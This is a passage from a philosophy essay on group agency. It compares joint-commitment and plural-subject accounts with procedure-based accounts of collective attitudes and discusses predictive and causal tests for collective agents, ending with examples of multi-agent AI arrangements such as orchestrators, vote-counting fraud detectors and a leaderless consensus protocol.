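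Schmitz thinks that two people can become a couple, or merely the joint subject of a walk, by representing themselves as such. This may seem like magic, but he compares it to a child learning to say "I" and to tell the story of her own life. She existed before, but she becomes a new kind of being by understanding herself in a new way. Two people have to share the work of becoming a "we", so the man in the shop cannot do it alone. Schmitz can therefore explain why there is no "we" with the dummy without supposing that the man's thought differs in form from the one he would have with a real partner.

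Schmitz also says more about organisations than Schmid does. He argues that people can take a position in a role, as when a chairwoman gives an order as chairwoman or a committee makes a recommendation as a committee. The idea of roles describes the Vienna department better than a "sense of us" does, since colleagues can act for it in their roles while Schmid is away. It brings Schmitz closer to French's account of corporations, although Schmitz thinks people have to grow into a role and see the world from it before the organisation can work.

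Schmid would probably object that Schmitz's account brings back the original problem. If "we" represents other people, even as co-subjects, it can misrepresent them, and self-identification is lost. But Schmid already admits that "we" can go wrong, so he has little to lose by accepting Schmitz's explanation of how it goes right. He would have to give up the idea that the "sense of us" comes before any awareness of the other person. His claim about self-authorisation does not depend on that idea, because two people who are aware of each other as co-subjects can still be co-authors of what they intend.

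## Which comes first, the procedure or the plural subject

A housing cooperative that decides by majority vote has both a procedure and members who accept it as theirs. List and Pettit think the cooperative has attitudes of its own because it is organised to form coherent ones. Schmid thinks the voting rule has authority only because the members jointly accept it, and Gilbert traces its authority to a joint commitment. Almost any well-run group has both the organisation and the joint acceptance or commitment, so the disagreement is about which explains the other.

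### The regress argument

Townsend's puzzle about how a group could organise itself before it is an agent, combined with Schmid's view of authority, yields an argument for putting the plural subject first:

1. Suppose that a group can have attitudes only if it has an aggregation procedure.
2. A rule for combining people's opinions is a group's own procedure only if the members have adopted it and uphold it.
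3. Adopting and upholding a procedure is something that the members intentionally do together.
4. People who intentionally do something together have an attitude together, namely the intention to do it.
5. That intention would then need a procedure too, which the members must have adopted together earlier, and so on without end.
6. No group has adopted infinitely many procedures. So if any group has one, its members had some attitude together before they had a procedure.

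Suppose the founders of the cooperative use a show of hands to adopt majority voting. They can't cite majority voting to explain why the show of hands settled the matter, because they hadn't adopted it yet. At some point they acted together without an agreed procedure.

Townsend compares the difficulty to one that Hegel raised about who could frame a people's constitution. If the framers are only a heap of individuals, they lack the unity that a constitution presupposes. If they are already a people, they have an unwritten constitution and don't need to frame one.

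Pettit and Schweikard's idea that people can found a group agent by joint action could stop the regress at its first step, because joint action requires only individuals' intentions of the kind Bratman describes. Townsend reports that, in Pettit's usage, I can intend that something happen if I want it to happen and am in a position to do something about it. Each founder can therefore intend that they all adopt majority voting. She wants them to, and she can raise her hand, which she does partly because she expects the others to raise theirs. List and Pettit require organisation only for a group agent's attitudes, and the founders' joint intention isn't one, because the cooperative doesn't exist yet.

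On this reply, something shared does come before the procedure, but List and Pettit can accept that. Gilbert would still ask why a founder may not ignore the rule the first time she loses a vote. If the founders had only matching intentions to follow it, she could give up hers without asking anyone. Schmid would object that nobody can intend alone what only several people can do. But these are objections to Bratman's analysis of joint intention, and they apply equally when nobody is founding a group. The regress argument adds little to them, because it shows that a joint intention has to precede any procedure people adopt on purpose but leaves open whether that intention has a plural subject.

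People also use many procedures that nobody adopted. One spring, Rosa orders the seeds for everyone in an allotment society because she has a car. She does it again the next year, and a few years later the others bring her their lists and plant what she buys. Hegel similarly answered his own question by saying that a constitution comes into being over time without anyone making it. Townsend thinks this answer would free Pettit from the puzzle, but he expects Pettit to reject it because Pettit distrusts the Hegelian idea that some further force turns individuals into a single agent. But Rosa's seed orders need no such force, so Pettit could accept that procedures evolve without accepting the rest of Hegel's picture.

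A defender of plural subjects can answer that a habit becomes the group's way of deciding only when members treat it as theirs, for instance by telling a newcomer, "We get our seeds through Rosa." This moves the argument from adopting a procedure to upholding one. But it's not clear that people must uphold a procedure as a "we". Pettit requires only acquiescence, meaning that each member plays her part and accepts that others play theirs. He contrasts this with bees and ants, which can form something like a single agent through more or less mechanical responses, and he doesn't think people could serve a group through a mechanism they're unaware of. Still, each member can acquiesce for her own reasons, so the premise that members uphold a procedure together is stronger than the facts require.

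### How members come to identify with a group

List and Pettit agree that it matters whether members say "we". A group agent can reach conclusions that most of its members reject, and the members still have to carry them out. Vogel explains that if members come to see the group's decisions as alien, they may stop acting on those decisions, and the group then fails to act on its own intentions.

List and Pettit call this failure an identification gap. In Vogel's illustration, someone at a table says, "We should close the window," and another person does nothing because he doesn't identify with the people around him. Members who identify with a group respond without first working out who "we" are. List and Pettit compare them to an experienced pilot who responds directly to the instruments, while a beginner treats the readings as evidence to weigh against his own senses.

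List and Pettit also distinguish two uses of "we". When people say "we" are carrying a piano, the word is short for "he, she and I". When members speak for a group agent, it refers to a single centre of attitudes. List and Pettit say the second use arises when joint intentions lead to a group agent that identifies itself as one. Vogel, whose thesis Schmid supervised, complains that they never explain how this happens.

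Vogel points out that people who rescue a swimmer seem to do everything Pettit and Schweikard require for founding a group agent. They want to save him, they have a view about what would help, and one of them may tell the others what to do. Yet Pettit denies that they are a group agent. It doesn't help to add that the members of a real group agent identify with it, because that identification is what needed explaining.

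Vogel concludes that some sense of being a collective must come before any joint intention, and thinks Pettit cannot account for it. Schmid (2017), in *Holding Random Collections Collectively Responsible*, reads the last chapter of *Group Agency* as support for his own view. He takes the chapter to show that an organised group agent can exist only if its members are aware, as a "we", of what they are doing together.

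Pettit can answer part of this charge. The bathers lack "a plan, as it were, for making plans". They have settled only how to carry out this rescue, while a lifeboat crew has settled who will decide, and how, when the next boat capsizes in fog. This difference doesn't depend on how anyone uses the word "we".

It's harder to explain why a member of the crew readily obeys an order she thinks is wrong. List and Pettit suggest that she may adopt the group's point of view as her own, or that the group may arrange its incentives so that obeying serves her interests. Vogel objects that no organisational design could guarantee this for everyone, because people's preferences vary. That seems right for people who risk their lives at sea, so incentives alone are unlikely to explain their loyalty. But calling what the crew have "plural self-awareness" doesn't explain how they came to have it. Zahavi's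 complaint that Schmid doesn't say how a "we" begins applies here too.

### Three decisions by three partners

The argument in the other direction starts from people who already hold attitudes together. Ada, Ben and Chloe have just started a bakery and have never discussed how to make decisions.

On Monday, Ada and Ben argue for opening a second shop this year. Chloe would rather wait, but she says, "All right, let's do it," and is sincerely ready for this to be their plan. On Tuesday, Ada and Chloe want to buy a new oven this year. Ben would rather keep the old one, but he agrees just as sincerely. On Wednesday, Ben and Chloe go through the accounts and say that the bakery must not do both in one year. Ada would happily borrow the money to do both, but she accepts this.

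The partners' private opinions form the same pattern as those of the three judges in the breach of contract case. The three partners made every decision together, though, without counting votes. The impossibility theorem concerns rules for combining separate judgments, so it doesn't apply to the partners, but they have still contradicted themselves.

On Gilbert's account, they are jointly committed to all three plans on Thursday, because they have not cancelled any. Even if Wednesday's decision tacitly cancelled one of the earlier two, nothing they said determines which. Schmid's account gives a similar result. If a customer asks Ada whether they are opening a second shop, she can say yes with the authority of a co-author. She can also say yes if he asks about the oven, and no if he asks whether they will do both.

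It is even less clear what they will do. They may sign a lease or order an oven, depending on whether the letting agent or the oven salesman rings first. Their plans don't explain either outcome well, because the same plans would have supported the other one.

A defender of procedure accounts can conclude that accepting attitudes one at a time, however sincerely, doesn't give a group a set of attitudes that can guide it.

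Schmid's remarks on dissenting members, like the singer who opposes her choir's tour, suggest a reply. If her disagreement calls for further joint deliberation, so should a conflict between a group's own plans, and any of the partners can insist on Thursday that they resolve it. In his paper on random collections, Schmid adds that people are a plural agent because of whatever puts them under pressure to unify their attitudes, and they can be a plural agent before they have unified them. A man who has promised his Saturday to both his mother and his football team still has both intentions, which is why he has a problem. Similarly, if the partners had no attitudes as a group, they would have no conflict to resolve.

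This is a good reason to think that the partners have plans together despite the contradiction. List and Pettit could accept it, since they allow agents to be inconsistent now and then. Vogel reports that Pettit, in a 2007 paper, says that a group agent that fails to get its act together is still a group agent, though one that performs badly, and not a mere collection like the residents of a postal district. But we can't tell from Schmid's reply whether or how the partners will resolve the conflict.

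Gilbert can say that the partners are free to revise their joint commitments together, but all of them have to concur. If Ada won't give up the shop, Chloe won't give up the oven and Ben won't agree to a loan, they remain committed to doing the impossible. A joint commitment therefore lets each partner block a solution, even though it also gives each of them the standing to demand one. One person with conflicting plans, by contrast, can drop one without asking anybody.

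A procedure can do better, for example by letting two partners outvote the third on what to give up. But some procedures can still deadlock. Pettit admits that when straw votes conflict, the members may all refuse to change their votes, and then the group fails and may have to dissolve. One of his remedies is to let a committee dictate the change.

### Whether repairing conflicts is already a procedure

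Suppose the partners meet on Thursday and agree to put off buying the oven, and they deal with later conflicts in the same way. Whenever someone notices that two plans clash, they reopen both and talk until they have dropped one. This counts as an aggregation procedure, much like Pettit's straw votes but with conversation in place of voting. A plural subject that reliably keeps its attitudes coherent will therefore have a procedure, even if its members never think of it as one.

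A procedure must be a regular process, and procedure accounts would be trivial if every conversation counted as one. Handling one conflict successfully isn't enough, because there must be some fact about how the partners would handle the next, even if it never comes. Pettit similarly says that a group agent needs a settled basis for updating its attitudes as circumstances change, although it may not survive long enough to use it. Many new partnerships and many pairs of friends have no such basis.

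The practice of repair can account for the coherence of the partners' plans over time, but it doesn't explain how they already had a plan on Monday evening, when their plan to open a second shop had nothing to conflict with. If Ada had told the landlord that night that they weren't interested, Ben and Chloe could have protested that this wasn't what they had decided. Their protest would have been just as fair if the partnership had broken up on Thursday without ever settling a conflict. Explaining how they had a plan on Monday requires an account of what they did when they agreed.

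### Strangers who could save a swimmer

Five strangers on a beach see a swimmer in trouble. The current is too strong for any one of them, but two or three together could reach him. If they form a chain, both families of accounts can treat the strangers as intending to save him together, though Pettit would add that they are still not a group agent. The accounts differ on the case where nobody moves and the swimmer drowns.

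Schmid adapts a case of this kind from a 1970 paper by the philosopher Virginia Held. Passengers in a subway car watch a bully beat a defenceless person. Anyone who stepped in alone would be in danger, but two of them could stop him by acting together. Schmid asks whom we would blame, and for what.

The same question arises in the beach case. Nobody had a duty to swim out alone. We can blame each stranger for not calling to the others, but Schmid thinks this misses the main wrong, which is that the swimmer got no help. He calls this a responsibility gap.

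Schmid also considers a woman on the beach who does everything she can. She shouts, "Will anyone help me?" and the others look away. She has done nothing wrong, yet the group that failed includes her, because the strangers should have saved the swimmer together with her. Schmid infers that their failure isn't a sum of individual shares of blame, since her share is zero. He also thinks that only agents can deserve blame, so he concludes that the strangers were already an agent, though not an organised one.

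Sara Rachel Chant avoids this last step. In her example, three people hold one another at gunpoint while a child nearby is dying of thirst. None of them can safely lower a gun, but Chant holds the three responsible as a collection without treating them as an agent. Schmid replies that a collection can bear the kind of responsibility that goes with blame only if the failure to help the child is its own doing.

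For Schmid, the failure is the strangers' own if they know, or should know, in the first person plural what they have to do. He illustrates this with passengers who look out at an unlit train running alongside theirs. They see a beating in its windows and condemn the onlookers who do nothing, without realising that the windows reflect their own carriage. They know that a group is behaving badly, but not that they are that group. The strangers on the beach make no such mistake if they see the danger together and share a moral outlook. Schmid allows that physical barriers, such as separate train compartments, can prevent this.

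When Schmid presented the argument at a seminar in Belgrade, the philosopher Miljana Milojević objected that no agent exists until the strangers form a group. She compared them to a man whose spouse falls ill. If he isn't a doctor, he has a duty to call one, but the duty to treat the patient is the doctor's. The strangers likewise have a duty to form a group, but if they never form one, there is no agent to have the further duty to act as a group. Schmid answered that they are already a plural subject, because being an agent is basically being able to know what one is doing.

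Another participant, Aleksandar Fatić, observed that witnesses to street violence secretly watch one another's reactions, and each seems to have decided independently not to interfere. If the people on the beach behave like this, it may never be openly known among them that they all see the danger. The joint attention that Schmid requires may then be missing in just the cases where people fail to help.

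Milojević's description also seems at least as plausible as Schmid's, because the responsibility gap may not exist. If a bystander sees a man collapse and doesn't call an ambulance, we hold her partly responsible for his death, even though she couldn't have saved him herself. We can likewise hold each silent stranger partly responsible for the drowning, without a further agent to share the blame. The woman who shouted can still truthfully say that "we" failed, meaning that the rescue needed several people and did not happen.

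Even if Schmid is right, his strangers are an agent only in a thin sense, because they never formed an intention to save the swimmer. Like Pettit's rescuers, they also have no settled way of dealing with a different emergency. Schmid can say that they would again be under pressure to organise themselves, but this is a claim about what they ought to do, not what they would do.

### A firm whose members feel no "we"

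Imagine a parcel company in which nobody feels any loyalty. The drivers work for their wages, the managers for their bonuses and the directors for their fees. Depots report delays, a pricing office adjusts the charges, and the board closes routes that lose money.

On List and Pettit's account, this company is a group agent. They allow incentives to take the place of identification, and Pettit says that members may acquiesce unwillingly, like a worker who takes a job because the alternative is starvation. Members' participation has to be intentional only in a weak sense. A driver can knowingly keep the company going while aiming only at his pay, just as a mountaineer knowingly risks her health though the risk is not part of her aim.

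This condition is still stricter than List and Pettit's earlier definition suggests. The recruits in the smuggling network don't know it exists, so Pettit would hardly count them as members. He would have to say that the people who run the network use the recruits, or that the group agent is smaller than it looks.

Plural-subject accounts have more trouble with the parcel company. Gilbert can again look for a joint commitment among the directors alone. Schmid can look for a sense of "we" that people have without noticing it, as when a driver who dislikes the company tells a customer, "We don't deliver on Sundays." But if the driver and everyone else say "we" only for convenience, Schmid seems to have to say that the company has no intentions of its own.

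That is hard to reconcile with what the company can do. Pettit distinguishes reporting an intention from avowing and pledging one. Someone who avows an intention gives up the excuse that she misread her own mind, and someone who pledges one also gives up the excuse that she changed it. A company can do both, because its authorised spokesperson settles what its intentions are rather than guessing at them. When it guarantees delivery by Friday, the customer can rely on this without asking whether anyone at the company feels part of a "we".

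Indifference does make the company fragile. Suppose the pricing manager earns a bonus for winning customers by promising next-day delivery, while the fleet manager earns one for saving fuel by sending out vans every other day. If nobody sees the conflict as "ours", people will resolve it only if it affects their own pay, and the company can't attach a bonus to every problem in advance. People who cared about the company would catch some of these conflicts early. But a company that copes badly with surprises can still have had intentions while its incentives worked, so the case counts against making a felt "we" a condition of corporate attitudes.

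### Single intentions and lasting systems of attitudes

In cases of a single joint intention, such as the friends' walk, the two families of views differ over whether the intention belongs to the friends as a pair or consists of what each of them intends. This dispute isn't really about procedures, and it would be the same if majority voting never produced a contradiction.

Procedures become important when a group has to keep many connected attitudes consistent for years, but here the accounts are largely compatible. Gilbert and Schmid can grant that a lasting group needs some regular way to deal with conflicts, and List and Pettit can grant that its founders may first have needed a joint intention, without either side giving up much.

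Much of the apparent conflict therefore comes from reading claims about lasting agents as claims about every shared intention, or the reverse. The two families still give incompatible answers about groups at the extremes. Schmid finds an agent among unorganised strangers, and List and Pettit find one in a company whose members merely go along. List and Pettit have the better case about the company, because its intentions explain what it does and other people can hold it to them. Schmid's case for the strangers depends on a view of blame that his opponents can reasonably reject.

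## Accounts that require neither a procedure nor a joint commitment

Two views of group agency start from neither a joint commitment nor a rule for combining opinions. Some philosophers think a group really has attitudes if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it will do. For example, someone who has watched a parcel company close several loss-making routes can predict that it will close the next one, without knowing how the board votes or whether the drivers feel part of a "we". Carol Rovane argues instead that a group is an agent when its members reason as one.

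### Predicting a group as one predicts a person

We can predict something's behaviour by treating it as rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expecting it to act accordingly. Daniel Dennett calls this the intentional stance. Interpretationism is the view that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way really has the beliefs and desires we attribute to it, even if some predictions fail.

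Deborah Tollefsen (2002), in *Collective intentionality and the social sciences*, argues that certain groups are literally agents with intentions. In *Organizations as true believers* (2002), she uses the Ford Motor Company as an example. When petrol prices rise, Ford wants to avoid losses on its large vehicles and believes that fewer people will buy them. We can therefore predict that Ford will cut their prices, even if we don't know who at the company sets them.

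The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* treats such success as initial evidence that these ascriptions are not simply false, but grants that false theories can also explain a lot. For example, navigators can find their way by assuming that the sun circles the earth. An interpretationist can answer that Ford has the belief because its behaviour fits the pattern, and that the belief is not a hidden mechanism that a reliable prediction might get wrong.

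Tollefsen's full account is stricter than this predictive test. Her *Interpreting Organizations* adds that an agent needs a rational point of view, from which it deliberates and for which it can bear responsibility. According to a review of her *Groups as Agents*, the book concentrates on structured groups that have decision-making processes and survive changes of membership. The test doesn't mention a procedure, but her main examples all have one.

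### Ants, markets and stampedes

Many foraging ants leave a scent trail on their way back from food, and other ants tend to follow the stronger trail. Ants on a shorter path return sooner, so its scent builds up faster and more ants take it. An observer can predict much of this behaviour by supposing that the colony wants food and knows the shortest way to it, although no ant has compared the paths.

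The colony does quite well on the predictive test, but it is not a clear counterexample to procedure accounts. Laying and following scent is a regular process that turns the ants' contributions into something like a view of where the food is, so it could count as an aggregation procedure even though no one does the aggregating. The colony shows that a group can behave purposefully without a joint commitment or any sense of "we", though Gilbert and Schmid were not trying to explain insect behaviour. Tollefsen requires a rational point of view, which would exclude the colony if nothing in it deliberates.

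A prediction market has something that looks more like beliefs. List reports that the price of a bet on Barack Obama fell in 2012 after he seemed to do worse than Mitt Romney in their first debate. Traders could also bet on compound claims, such as Obama winning and Apple shares rising. So the market could have many connected degrees of belief. Traders looking for a sure profit would tend to keep these coherent.

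The market's desires are harder to identify. A price of 60 cents doesn't lead it to campaign for a candidate or insure itself against a defeat. Supposing that it wants accurate prices would explain why it reacted to the debate, but would predict badly in a bubble, when traders buy because they expect others to pay even more. The simpler assumption that each trader wants to make money can explain both cases, so there is little reason to attribute a goal to the market as well.

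Interpreting a stampeding crowd as an agent stops yielding correct predictions as soon as circumstances change. Suppose a theatre audience smells smoke and rushes to the main door. We can predict the rush by saying that the crowd believes there is a fire and wants to get out. But if the main door jams while a side door stands open, an agent that wanted to get out would use the side door. The crowd keeps pushing towards the main door, because each person follows the one in front and few can see another exit. List compares treating a stampede as an agent to treating an avalanche or an erupting volcano as one.

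An example from Searle, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows why it matters what a group would do if things went differently. In one case, people sitting on the grass run for shelter when it starts to rain. In the other, actors make the same movements as part of a play. Searle thinks only the actors have a collective intention. An interpretationist can't find the difference in the running itself, but the two groups would probably respond differently to a mishap. If one actor missed her cue, the others might wait for her, while the people escaping the rain would have no reason to.

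### The burden of proof

List uses much the same test, but he places the burden of proof on whoever says that a group is an agent, whereas we already presume that individual people are agents. This difference matters most when two explanations predict equally well. For example, we can explain why the people on the grass ran by saying that the group wanted to stay dry or that each person did. Since we already know that the people have desires, List can reasonably prefer the second explanation.

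This reply limits what observers may claim, but it doesn't show that a group without a procedure lacks attitudes. The presumption against groups can also weaken with experience. People have dealt with trading companies for centuries, so they have better reason to expect a new airline to behave like an agent than a crowd in a theatre. The airline's organisation is then part of the evidence, because the airline resembles other companies whose behaviour has made sense.

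### Reasoning from a shared point of view

Rovane starts from an ideal of good reasoning, in which a person removes contradictions among her beliefs, sorts out her priorities, identifies her options and works out which is best given everything she thinks. People often fall short of this ideal, but someone committed to it can criticise herself for failing, and others can argue with her about her reasons. Rovane thinks that several people can pursue the ideal together, and that when they do, they form one agent with a single point of view.

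Rovane's main example is her own philosophy department at Columbia University, which had to decide what to require of its doctoral students. Her colleagues disagreed about languages, logic, history and examinations, while she wanted no standard requirement except the dissertation. If they had voted on each requirement separately, the programme might have been incoherent, because people who vote the same way often do so for different reasons. They could have voted on complete packages instead. But if a student had then asked why she had to learn a language, the department could only have told her that most members had voted for the package, for various reasons.

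This is why Rovane denies that aggregation alone is reasoning. A voting rule combines people's conclusions but not the reasoning behind them. Suppose that, in the breach of contract case, Judges 1 and 2 both find that there was a contract. Judge 1 relies on a signed letter, while Judge 2 thinks the letter is a forgery and relies on a handshake. The premise-based court can derive a consistent verdict from its findings, but it has no reason of its own for thinking that there was a contract. That finding gives little guidance for a later case with a similar letter and no handshake.

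Rovane's alternative is for members to pool the relevant considerations and work out together what they imply. Her department, for example, wanted students to be able to read and talk to philosophers who don't write in English. But a language certificate is worth little unless the standard is high, and reaching it takes time away from philosophy. Requiring only one language would save time but partly defeat the purpose. Rovane could help work through these considerations even though she would have dropped the requirement if the decision had been hers alone.

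She finds the same method in the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb. General Groves wanted to keep the teams of scientists apart for security, but Robert Oppenheimer insisted that they meet. He told them to work out together what all their findings meant, rather than come with conclusions to defend.

Rovane infers that the thinking she does for the department is the department's rather than hers, and that one human being can therefore contain more than one agent. This goes further than her account of group reasoning requires. A trustee who sets aside her own wishes and asks what is best for a charity still seems to be the one doing the reasoning.

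A more practical difficulty is that members may disagree about how much each consideration matters. After three meetings, everyone in the department may understand all the arguments about languages, and half may still think that fluency matters more than time. Rovane says that members can keep reassessing their priorities until they work out what all the considerations together imply, but the department may need a decision before the next students arrive. She could allow a final vote if the department then treated the stated reasons as binding on its later decisions, since she counts any method that reliably responds to reasons as deliberation.

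This would bring Rovane closer to List and Pettit. Regularly pooling reasons is an informal aggregation procedure in the broad sense, and it resembles the discussion that follows Pettit's straw votes. Rovane gives a good argument that a group doesn't need a formula for counting opinions, but the group still has to reach a conclusion, because a department can't give its students requirements if it never stops arguing about them.

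Her account also applies unevenly to the two friends. If they talk about the rain, the daylight and their tired legs before choosing the river, they have briefly reasoned as one, but if one says "River?" and the other picks up her coat, they have hardly deliberated. Rovane allows agents to act without deliberating as long as they are committed to being rational, so she could still count the friends as a group agent. But she would then have to explain how two people come to share that commitment, which is close to the question Gilbert tries to answer.

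### A causal test for collective agents

*Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) gives the predictive test a mathematical form. It starts with a detailed causal model containing several agents and asks whether a simpler model can replace them with a single agent. The simpler model must correctly predict the effects of interventions, which are deliberate changes to part of the system. For the theatre crowd, it would have to predict what happens when someone blocks the main door.

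The test uses two translations. The function τ turns outcomes in the detailed model into outcomes in the simple one, for example by summarising citizens' votes as a country's policy. The function ω does the same for interventions, for example by turning a tax on certain citizens into a change in the country's preferences. For every intervention y that ω can translate, the two models must give the same probabilities:

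P(τ(V) after y) = P*(V* after ω(y))

V stands for the variables in the detailed model, and the asterisks mark the simple model. Intervening in the detailed model and then summarising the result should give the same answer as translating the intervention first and using the simple model to predict the result.

An agent in these models is anything that chooses rationally given some utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Jørgensen and colleagues mainly use best response as the standard of rationality, which means that an agent chooses whatever gives it the highest expected utility, given what everyone else is doing.

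They apply the test to actor-critic systems, a common design for programs that learn from rewards. The actor chooses an action, and the critic predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor's utility is the critic's prediction, and the critic's utility rises as its prediction error falls, so neither aims at the reward itself.

Suppose such a program steers a delivery robot that earns a reward of 1 for arriving on time. It arrives on time with probability 0.8 if its corridor is clear and 0.2 if the corridor is busy. The left corridor is clear a quarter of the time and the right one three quarters of the time. The most accurate predictions are:

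- left: 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35
- right: 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.65

The actor chooses the right corridor because the critic's prediction for it is higher. A single agent seeking the reward would make the same choice. If building work makes the right corridor busier than the left and the probabilities swap, an accurate critic changes its predictions and the robot goes left. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the two models match for any such probabilities. The system as a whole therefore pursues the reward, although neither the actor nor the critic does.

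### Two agents with the same goal

Sharing a goal is not enough to pass the test. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example with two agents who share one utility function, which we can apply to the two friends. Suppose the friends cannot contact each other, and each must go to either the river or the castle. Meeting at the river is worth 2 to both, meeting at the castle is worth 1, and missing each other is worth nothing.

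Two friends would both prefer to meet at the river, but if each expects the other to be at the castle, each does best to go there. Friends who respond to their expectations of each other may therefore end up at either place, whereas a single agent directing them both would always choose the river. The simple model doesn't fit the pair's behaviour, so the pair is not a collective agent in this sense.

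It succeeds if each friend chooses as though the other will adapt to her choice. Both then go to the river, as a single agent would have them do. Whether they pass depends on how they reason about each other, so they could pass without having spoken. Gilbert would deny that they had an intention as a pair in that case, because neither had expressed readiness to commit to anything.

### Five countries and 1,000 citizens

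Jørgensen and colleagues also simulated five countries, with 1,000 citizens in total, that each vote on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is aq − bq² − dQ², where q is her own country's pollution, Q is the total for all five, and a, b and d vary from citizen to citizen. Citizens benefit from some pollution at home, but the benefit falls if there is too much, and the total pollution harms them.

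The interventions reduce how much particular citizens gain from pollution, as a tax or a campaign might. The simple model treats each country as one agent with a utility function of the same form. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a neural network on 1,000 interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in their country's preferences, then tested it on 500 new interventions. They compared its errors with those of a baseline that always predicts the pollution levels from before the intervention.

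| Voting rule | Error | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median voting | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, citizens report their preferences, and a system of payments gives them an incentive to be honest. The country then chooses the level with the highest total utility for its citizens. The sum of their utility functions has the same form as the individual functions, so we know in advance that an exact translation exists. The remaining error reflects how well the network learned it.

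The result for median voting, in which each country adopts the middle one of its citizens' preferred levels, is more informative because treating each country as an agent still predicts its policy well, even though no such proof is available.

Under the random dictator rule, the country follows the preferences of one citizen chosen by lot. After each draw it does what its dictator wants, much like a court that adopts all of Judge 2's opinions. But the network has to assign the country one set of preferences without information about whom the lot will pick, so its poor result does not show that such a country has no coherent goal. If the same dictator stayed in power for twenty years, her preferences would predict the country's policy well. Failing to learn a mapping also doesn't prove that none exists.

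The simulation is a proof of concept, and Jørgensen and colleagues chose simplicity over realism. Each country decides only one quantity, so the votes can't produce the kind of contradiction that arose in the breach of contract case. Its good predictions are thus weak evidence about whether the same voting rules would keep a parliament consistent on many connected questions.

### Whether passing the test requires a procedure

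On the causal test, collective agency does not require an organised procedure, because the test is only whether a model with one agent predicts the effects of interventions. The actor and the critic do not vote, and no third component combines their aims. The reward they pursue together is not a compromise between the actor's aim of a high prediction and the critic's aim of an accurate one.

If "procedure" is defined broadly enough to include the flow of predictions from critic to actor, then almost anything that responds regularly to changes has one, and requiring a procedure excludes very little. The causal test measures something closer to List and Pettit's requirement of rationality than to the committees and voting rules they expect to satisfy it.

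A procedure is not sufficient either, and the best evidence for this is a theorem by Jørgensen and colleagues rather than the random dictator. They call an agent non-trivial if the way it chooses changes in some circumstances. They prove that a group is not a non-trivial agent if its members would keep the same policies whatever else changed, as long as the simple model preserves the information the group bases its choice on.

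A council committee might award building contracts by majority vote, with members who always vote for the lowest bid and would go on doing so even if the lowest bidders' buildings began to collapse. The committee has a clear procedure and never contradicts itself, but it doesn't adjust its policy to serve any goal. List and Pettit could accept this result, since they also want a group's attitudes to guide it as circumstances change.

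### What depends on the observer

The test is too easy to pass if an observer may choose any utility function. Something that values all outcomes equally does equally well whatever it does, so all its behaviour counts as rational. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that such a function makes no false predictions only because it makes no substantial ones. Their definition of a non-trivial agent doesn't fully solve the problem, because a stampede that turns when someone blocks its path changes its behaviour, and a utility function indifferent to everything still fits it. So an observer has to propose a definite goal and check whether it predicts what the crowd will do.

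Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that there is no objective measure of how goal-directed a system is. They think measures of goal-directedness show only how well a model fits a system. In one of their examples, a mouse in a maze runs towards a piece of cheese. It may want that piece, any cheese or just to stop being hungry, and all three goals predict the same run. If there is no cheese in the maze, no path is better than another, so we can't distinguish a mouse that is looking for cheese from one that is wandering about.

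Looking inside a system may not reveal its goals. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The programs did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that one goal can have too many different internal forms for such a search to work, though they admit that the programs' limitations may have contributed. The result covers only very simple networks, but it fits List's observation that courts, companies and states can form their attitudes in very different ways.

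Groups add a further complication because each member may have to reason about the others' reasoning. If two mice compete for the cheese and one walks away from it, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Rajcic and Søgaard note that the calculations quickly become unmanageable. A model that treats the group as one agent would avoid them, but checking that model still requires finding out how the individuals respond to at least some interventions.

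The uncertainty about the mouse's goal also applies to Ford. A price cut may mean that the company wants higher profits this year, a larger market share or satisfied dealers. One can often tell these goals apart by asking what Ford would do if they conflicted, for instance if it could gain market share only by selling at a loss. If two goals would lead Ford to act the same way in every case, an interpretationist should say that there is no further fact about which one it has.

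This makes some group attitudes less definite than people's talk about them suggests, but it doesn't leave everything to the observer. She can choose which goals to consider and how much detail to include, but her choices don't change whether the people in the theatre use the side door.

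## Procedure accounts applied to AI ecosystems with no single aggregator

An AI agent is a program that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages or placing orders, with little supervision. In a multi-party AI ecosystem, different developers, firms or users run the agents, which interact through messages, markets or shared resources. Often no person or program has the job of combining the agents' views. But a procedure can run without an aggregator, so on procedure accounts, whether such an ecosystem has attitudes of its own depends on how its agents interact.

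### Four arrangements

An insurer might use one model, often called an orchestrator, to direct several others. The orchestrator asks one model to read the customer's policy, another to examine photographs of the damaged car and a third to estimate the cost of repairs, then decides whether to pay, so it is the aggregator. The system meets List and Pettit's conditions for an agent, because it represents the claim, has the goal of settling it correctly, and pays or refuses accordingly. But it may not be a group agent. If the orchestrator forms every judgment itself and uses the other models like calculators, there is one agent with several tools. The system is more like a group if the other models' findings bind the orchestrator, for instance if it can't pay once the first model reports that the policy has lapsed.

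A bank might instead run five fraud detectors on every card payment and block the payment if at least three classify it as fraudulent. Here the aggregator is a short program that counts votes. The system represents payments as fraudulent or genuine and acts on this, so it is an agent in roughly the same trivial sense as a thermostat. It can't contradict itself as the court did, because it votes on only one question about each payment. It could do so if the models also voted on connected questions, such as whether someone has copied the card.

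Suppose four haulage firms share a loading dock, and each firm's agent keeps its own copy of the timetable. Any agent can propose a booking. The agents that accept it announce their approval to all the others, and each agent adds the booking to its copy once it has counted three approvals. Computer scientists call these rules a consensus protocol. This one has no leader, and no separate program counts the approvals.

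The protocol also keeps the copies from conflicting. If two firms want the nine o'clock slot, each booking needs three approvals. There are only four agents, so both bookings could succeed only if at least two agents approved both. The protocol forbids agents from doing this, so at most one booking can succeed as long as no more than one agent breaks the rule.

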